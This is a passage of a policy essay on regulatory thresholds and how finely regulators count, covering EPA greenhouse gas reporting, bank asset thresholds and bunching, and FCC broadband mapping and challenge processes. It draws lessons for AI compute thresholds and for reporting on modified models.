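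The factors also depend on the period over which warming is counted, and science can't settle which period to use. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within a couple of decades, so its factor is about 80 over 20 years but 28 over 100 years. With a factor of 80, the plant's total would be 52,000 tonnes, more than twice the threshold. The choice between them depends on whether one is more worried about warming by 2045 or by 2125. EPA collects the tonnes of each gas separately, so anyone who disagrees with the factors can redo the sum.

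How emissions are measured can matter more than the factor used to convert them. Oil and gas companies mostly estimate their leaks, and in May 2024 EPA issued a rule to strengthen and expand their methane reporting. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), which draws on documents obtained under freedom of information law, reports that in 2025 an industry consultant predicted some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times under the new method. Another consultant put the increase at roughly 16 percent. An increase of 16 percent would take the example plant's reported methane from 500 to 580 tonnes and put the plant over the threshold at the old factor of 25, even if its actual leaks had not changed.

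### What counts as one facility

For most industries, a facility is all the equipment on one site, or on adjoining sites, under common ownership or control. This definition suits a refinery but not oil and gas production, where a company may have hundreds of small well pads scattered across several counties.

EPA therefore wrote a special definition that counts all the production equipment one company owns or operates in a single geological basin as one facility. Suppose a company has 300 well pads in a basin, each emitting 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. If every pad were a facility, each would be far below the 25,000-tonne threshold and none would have to report. Under the basin definition, the company has one facility emitting 120,000 tonnes and must report it.

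Oil companies objected when EPA proposed this, because other air pollution rules treat a facility as a place. The basin definition also depends heavily on ownership. If the company sold its wells in equal shares to six buyers, each buyer would have 20,000 tonnes and none would have to report. A company with 50 pads in each of two basins wouldn't have to report either, although its 40,000 tonnes would be well over the threshold if all its pads were in one basin.

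Courts have been less willing to group distant wells when a rule requires more than reporting. For air permits, EPA had treated a gas treatment plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, as a single source because they worked together. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this in a case brought by the owner, Summit Petroleum, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, not to whether sites depend on each other. EPA later settled on a quarter of a mile for oil and gas sites that share equipment. The same wells can therefore be one facility for reporting and dozens of sources for permits, which is untidy but reasonable, since a report costs much less than a permit.

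The 2024 methane rule kept the basin as the facility but required companies to break down their figures by well pad. This approach lets a regulator apply the threshold to a large unit and still see the smaller units within it.

In 2022, Congress created a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes. Any change to the definition, whether in the factors, the methods or the facility boundary, could then have cost a company money. According to EPA (2026), Congress and President Trump cancelled the agency's rule for collecting the charge in March 2025, and a law Trump signed that July postponed the charge to emissions from 2034 onwards.

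### The proposal to end most reporting

EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (September 2025) proposed to end the programme for most industries. Forty-six of the 47 source categories would have stopped reporting after their 2024 figures. In the remaining category, oil and gas, local distribution networks would have stopped reporting permanently, and the other nine segments would have paused until reporting year 2034, when the methane charge is due to start.

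Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the programme, while Santarsiero found that the industry was privately pressing for looser methane rules. In 2023, an analyst told a trade group that the revised method would be a "major PR headache" because companies would have to explain to investors why previously unreported emissions were suddenly appearing.

In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to October. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the delay affected about 8,200 large emitters and that the agency expected to finalize the repeal by October. In August, Santarsiero wrote that the agency was still expected to carry out the overhaul. The postponement alone delayed the 2025 figures for officials and researchers by at least seven months.

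### Modified models and mixed training

Chemicals law suggests that a modified AI model should usually stay within the original's entry, as a nanoform does under REACH, and get its own description once a property relevant to danger has clearly changed. If repeated tests of a model's success at finding software flaws have a standard deviation of 3 points, EPA's seven-standard-deviation rule would require a new description after a rise from 40 to 70 percent but not after a change of tone. The EU's one-third rule for modified models is based on the work that went into a change, which is easier to calculate but a weaker guide to the result. A regulator should write the grouping criteria before the reporting duty starts, since ECHA was still working on its criteria five years after its duty started. It should also cover customers who modify models. For training compute, today's laws count operations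 from pre-training and reinforcement learning equally. A model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 4 × 10^25, but if each reinforcement learning operation counted ten times, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26 and the model would pass the American threshold. Nobody knows the right weight, it would change as methods improved, and every revision would change who has to report. It would be better to keep the simple sum for the threshold and have developers report each kind of training separately, so that regulators can recalculate the total when they learn more.

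## Banks and broadband: where to set a size threshold and how finely to count

An American factory that passes 25,000 tonnes of emissions has to file a yearly report. A bank that passes a size threshold may have to raise more capital, hold safer assets and undergo government stress tests, so it has a much stronger reason to stop growing just below the threshold. Economists have looked for banks that do this, and their results give some idea of how companies respond to a fixed threshold.

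### The $50 billion line

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $50 billion in total assets to hold more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and more liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). These banks also faced regular stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession. Banks above a lower threshold of $10 billion faced inspections by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a cap on card-payment fees, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

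Anyone can look up a bank's total assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes a single size test as objective and transparent, but warns that it can create distorting "cliff" effects. Size is also only a rough guide to risk. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes that small banks may be more likely to fail because their risks are more concentrated. Many economists think that a bank endangers the wider system mainly through its complexity and its links to other banks. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* says that an asset threshold is a simple, inexpensive substitute for measuring these factors if size is correlated with them. Defenders of compute thresholds make much the same argument about AI.

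The $50 billion threshold did not rise with inflation, so it covered more banks as the economy grew. A bank that had $35 billion in 2010 and grew by 5 percent a year would have crossed it in 2018, even if every other bank had grown just as fast.

That year, Congress passed a law that applied the stricter standards automatically only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could decide whether to apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion no longer had to meet them. Supporters said the change matched the rules to the risks, while opponents expected the benefits to go mainly to the banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019).

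The rules that regulators then wrote to carry out the law replaced the single large-bank group with four categories (Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues, 2019, *Visual Memorandum*).

| Category | Total assets | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years; liquidity rules |
| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Federal Reserve test every year; the bank's own test every other year; tighter capital and liquidity rules |
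| II | $700 billion or more | The bank's own test every year; stricter liquidity rules; paper losses on some bonds reduce its capital |
| I | Globally important banks, whatever their assets | Extra capital on top of everything else |

Regulators also look at factors such as short-term borrowing and international business, so they can put a bank in a higher category than they would based on its assets alone.

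### The score for globally important banks

Regulators choose the banks in Category I with a score instead of an asset threshold. The score has five equally weighted parts: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard it would be for competitors to take over the bank's services (Cleveland Fed, *Sizing Up Systemic Risk*, 2017).

For each part, regulators work out the bank's share of the total for a worldwide group of large banks. They then average the five shares:

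Score = 10,000 × average of the five shares

A bank that scores 130 or more is classified as globally important. Suppose one bank has 2 percent of the group's total size but only 0.5 percent of each of the other totals. Its average is 0.8 percent and its score is 80, so it is not classified as globally important. A bank half as large, with 1 percent of the size and 2 percent of each of the other totals, averages 1.8 percent and scores 180, so it has to hold the extra capital.

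Because the score uses shares, general growth in banking doesn't push more banks over 130, but a bank can't work out its score without knowing the other banks' figures. A compute threshold tied to the largest training run involves the same trade-off. Because the score combines several measures, a bank near 130 can also lower it without shrinking overall, for instance by running down its foreign business. The European Commission considers seven criteria when it designates an AI model, but the AI Act sets no weights for them, so a provider can't calculate the result in advance.

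### Whether banks stay under a line

If a threshold made no difference to banks, their sizes should be spread fairly smoothly on both sides of it. A cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, suggests that some banks are limiting their size to stay under it.

The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the areas where they take deposits. A reform made the rules more demanding for banks above $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks bunched significantly below that line from 1996 to 2004, but not from 1986 to 1993, before the reform. The lack of bunching in the earlier period shows that a preference for round numbers does not by itself explain the later pattern.

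Researchers found similar behaviour after Dodd-Frank. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) report in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly. New York Fed economists also found some evidence for the old anecdote that banks avoid crossing $10 billion in assets or wait to cross it with a big merger.

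Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. If a bank could earn another $3 million a year by growing past a threshold but stays below it, the bank presumably expects the rules to cost at least that much. From the shape of the whole cluster, they estimated that regulation cost a $50 billion bank about $4.16 million a year, or 0.52 percent of its profits. That would pay for 52 extra compliance officers, but is much less than most surveys of banks suggest. Only about $1 million of it came from crossing $50 billion, and the rest came from the rules that start at $10 billion. The estimate may be somewhat low, because banks can't control their size exactly and some that wanted to stay under the threshold will have failed to.

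The 2019 categories gave economists another chance to look. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) uses quarterly figures from 2016 to 2023 and compares the spread of bank sizes before and after the change:

- **$50 billion:** Before the change, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below the line. Afterwards the share fell, and banks crossed the line about twice as often.
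- **$100 billion:** Sizes between $80 billion and $120 billion were fairly even before the change. Afterwards there was a cluster at around $90 billion.
- **$250 billion:** Bunching increased, but less clearly.

The difference between the two new thresholds makes sense, because a bank that passes $100 billion faces new kinds of requirements, while one that passes $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of the requirements it already has. The bunching at $50 billion also faded once that threshold no longer mattered, which is good evidence that the rule had caused the bunching.

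Still, few banks are this large. Four crossed $100 billion in the years before the change and five after it, and a single bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would supply 16 of the observations. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks larger in those years. The study supports the view that thresholds slow growth at some banks, but they clearly don't stop banks from growing.

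### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to about $210 billion. It invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors panicked, and the bank collapsed within two days. The bank was in Category IV, and because of phase-in periods its first Federal Reserve stress test wasn't due until 2024.

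The Federal Reserve published a review that April with four main findings. The bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. Supervisors hadn't appreciated how vulnerable it was becoming as it grew, and when they did find problems, they hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Finally, the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, together with a shift in supervisory policy, had lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. The review concluded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

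Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a client memo from a law firm, disputes the fourth finding. The firm reads the report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as placing more blame on supervisory staff and hardly any on the looser rules. It dismisses the Federal Reserve's own review as a self-assessment that staff wrote under extreme time pressure. That criticism is fair, since supervisors had an obvious reason to blame the rules. But the firm concedes that the looser rules did reduce supervision while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, the size range that Congress had released from the stricter standards.

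Neither side disputes that supervision was lighter while the bank was growing towards $100 billion, but they disagree about how much the rules mattered at the end. Frontier AI companies grow much faster than banks, so a long phase-in after they cross a threshold would be a bigger mistake.

The new categories saved money for banks between $50 billion and $100 billion and made each step up in requirements smaller for the rest. Supervisors now apply four sets of requirements instead of one, and the Federal Reserve's review counted that complexity as part of the problem. A multi-factor score adds work for banks, which must report many more figures, and for supervisors, who must check them.

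### Counting broadband by census block

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has to count how many people can get fast internet at home. It started collecting data from internet providers on Form 477 in 2000. Providers at first listed postal codes, then census tracts from 2008 and census blocks from 2013, according to *Red is Sus* (Nabi, Ritter and colleagues, 2024). A block, the smallest area the US census uses, may be one side of a city street or many square miles of farmland.

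The FCC treated a whole block as served if a provider could serve a single location in it. If a rural county has 1,000 homes in 25 blocks of 40, and a provider can reach five homes in each block, only 125 homes can get service, but the official figure would be 1,000. The rule did much less harm in cities, because many urban blocks are tiny and some contain only one home (Phoenix Center 2019). The rule could only overstate coverage, and it did so most where people were most likely to need help.

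The FCC officially counted 14.5 million people without broadband at the end of 2019, down 46 percent in three years. Broadband then meant at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads (25/3). Telecompetitor, a trade publication, noted that the FCC had carefully referred to people living in *areas* without broadband. The count therefore left out anyone without service who lived in a block where a neighbour had it.

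Independent researchers thought the true number was higher. BroadbandNow's *Broadband Overstated in Every State* compared the FCC's data with the address checkers on providers' own websites. In 22.1 percent of the 113,686 combinations of address and provider it checked, the provider's website showed no service. The share of homes without broadband may have been lower, because another company might have served the same address. In 2018 Microsoft estimated from its own software data that about 163 million Americans were not using the internet at broadband speeds. This is a much weaker guide to availability, since many of those people could have bought a faster connection but hadn't.

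Some filings were also wrong. AT&T admitted that it had reported service in nearly 3,600 blocks where it didn't offer it, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T gave FCC false broadband-coverage data in parts of 20 states*. Providers can gain from such errors, because competitors can't get subsidies to serve places that appear to have service already. The FCC fined Jefferson County Cable for deliberately overstating its coverage to keep a competitor from getting a subsidy.

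### Counting individual locations

In March 2020 Congress passed the Broadband DATA Act, which required the FCC to map home broadband location by location, let the public challenge the map, and audit providers' claims. The FCC had begun planning similar changes in 2019, and the Act turned most of its plan into law, according to the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

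The new system starts with a list of every building that could have broadband, which a contractor, CostQuest, compiles for the FCC. Twice a year, each provider marks the buildings it serves or could connect within ten business days, and reports the technology and maximum speed. Providers can't claim a building that isn't on the list, even if they already serve it, so the public can ask the FCC to add missing ones. These requests have added more than 640,000 buildings. The first map came out in November 2022.

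The table shows how the count changed. Three of the totals come from converting the FCC's percentages, assuming a population of about 335 million.

| Date of data | Unit | Speed (megabits per second) | Share with service | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Census block | 25/3 | 98.2% | About 6 million |
| December 2022 | Location | 25/3 | 95.7% | About 14 million |
| December 2022 | Location | 100/20 | – | Over 24 million |
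| June 2025 | Location | 100/20 | 96.9% | About 10 million |

TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted 2024 Section 706 Report* (2024) gives the percentages for 2021 and 2022, along with the FCC's warning that they aren't directly comparable. Networks don't disappear from millions of homes in a year, so most of the rise from 6 million to 14 million must be due to the new method. The FCC raised its speed benchmark in the same report, which explains the figure of over 24 million in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Raises Speed Benchmark for Fixed Broadband Services* (2024). The official number roughly quadrupled even though the networks hardly changed.

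In August 2026 the FCC (2026) reported that the number of people without 100/20 service had dropped by about 43 percent in two years. These figures exclude satellites, which nominally cover almost every location. Including them would reduce the count to nearly zero, but Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* cites a finding that Starlink customers got those speeds only 44.7 percent of the time. The FCC published estimates both with and without satellites, which is a good way to handle a disputed definition.

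Counting locations hasn't ended the overstatement of coverage. A 2025 audit used more than 109,000 address checks to estimate that 26 million people had no 100/20 Mbps service, 6.4 million more than the FCC's figure, according to CircleID's *America's Broadband Blind Spot*. Providers still supply the data, and a more precise unit doesn't make them report more accurately.

### What happened when outsiders could object

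Anyone can challenge a provider's claim about a building. The provider has 60 days to concede or dispute the challenge, and loses automatically if it doesn't respond. If it disputes the challenge, the two sides have another 60 days to agree. If they don't, the FCC decides within 90 days. A case can end in two weeks or take more than seven months. Individuals need to give only a brief reason. State governments and other groups that challenge many locations at once need specific evidence for each, and the FCC doesn't accept speed tests as evidence.

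Challengers disputed about 3.6 million claims on the first map. Nabi and colleagues give the outcomes.

| Outcome | Challenges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider conceded | 1,408,171 | 39% |
| Provider conceded because service had changed | 814,432 | 22% |
| FCC ruled for the challenger | 276,409 | 8% |
| Challenger withdrew | 533,494 | 15% |
| FCC ruled for the provider | 590,976 | 16% |

Nabi and colleagues count the first three rows as successes, 69 percent in all, and treat them as evidence that the original claims were wrong. This goes a little too far, because the FCC created the "service changed" response in 2023 for providers that said their claim had been right on the filing date but was no longer true. Without that group, challengers still proved an error or got the provider to admit one in about 46 percent of cases. Providers conceded most of the successful challenges without a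 ruling, and they won about two-thirds of the cases that reached the FCC.

Ten states accounted for about 90 percent of the challenges, and the vast majority were bulk filings, according to Telecompetitor's *As FCC Refines Broadband Map Challenge Process, It's Pretty Much an Anti-Climax*. States had a strong incentive to file, because the government's $42 billion broadband programme gave each state money in proportion to its number of unserved locations. Errors remained in places where nobody had the time or staff to object.

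Under the new method, providers must list buildings one by one twice a year and defend the list when somebody disputes it. They still file Form 477, which now counts subscriptions. The FCC has eased some of these requirements. In 2025 it dropped a rule that a licensed professional engineer must certify each filing, because such engineers were scarce and expensive. In May 2026 it assigned its own staff to correct the map after a failed audit, so providers no longer have to file a correction within 30 days.

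That moved work to the FCC, which already had to rule on more than 860,000 of the challenges to the first map. The agency is now considering whether to let providers rebut challenges by sending it network data directly, partly to reduce the load on its staff. Challengers also bear a large share of the burden. GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists small communities and providers with limited resources among those likely to struggle with bulk challenges. GAO recommended that the FCC help them, and the FCC agreed. In July 2026, NTCA (2026), the trade group for small rural providers, complained to the FCC that overclaiming carries too little risk and that companies that repeatedly submit false data face no penalty.

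Software could make checking cheaper. Nabi and colleagues trained a model on challenge results and public speed tests, with about 750,000 observations from 911 providers, to predict which claims would fail. It rated a bad claim as more suspicious than a good one over 98 percent of the time, and it picked out Jefferson County Cable's false claim. The results may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers counted every "service changed" case as a false claim, but the model would still help the FCC decide where to look first.

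### Compute just under the line, and challenges to AI filings

An AI developer could stay under a compute threshold more easily than a bank can stay under an asset threshold, because the developer chooses the size of a training run, while a bank's size depends partly on its depositors. A licensing rule would give developers more reason to do so than a reporting duty. Bunching would be hard to prove from outside, because public compute estimates are too rough and there are too few models near 10^26 FLOP to show a cluster. A regulator could detect it if developers had to send a short notice for any model above, say, a third of the threshold, which would also make the increase in obligations at the threshold less abrupt. Outsiders should be able to contest a filing or report a missing one, but hardly anyone outside a company knows how much compute it used, whereas a broadband customer knows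 whether their house has internet. Challenges would work best on things outsiders can observe, such as an unreported release or a model whose published weights come from another company's. Useful challenges to compute figures would come from employees and cloud companies, and the regulator would need to accept their evidence in confidence. The regulator should copy the FCC's rule that a company loses a challenge if it doesn't answer in time, and add a real penalty for false filings.
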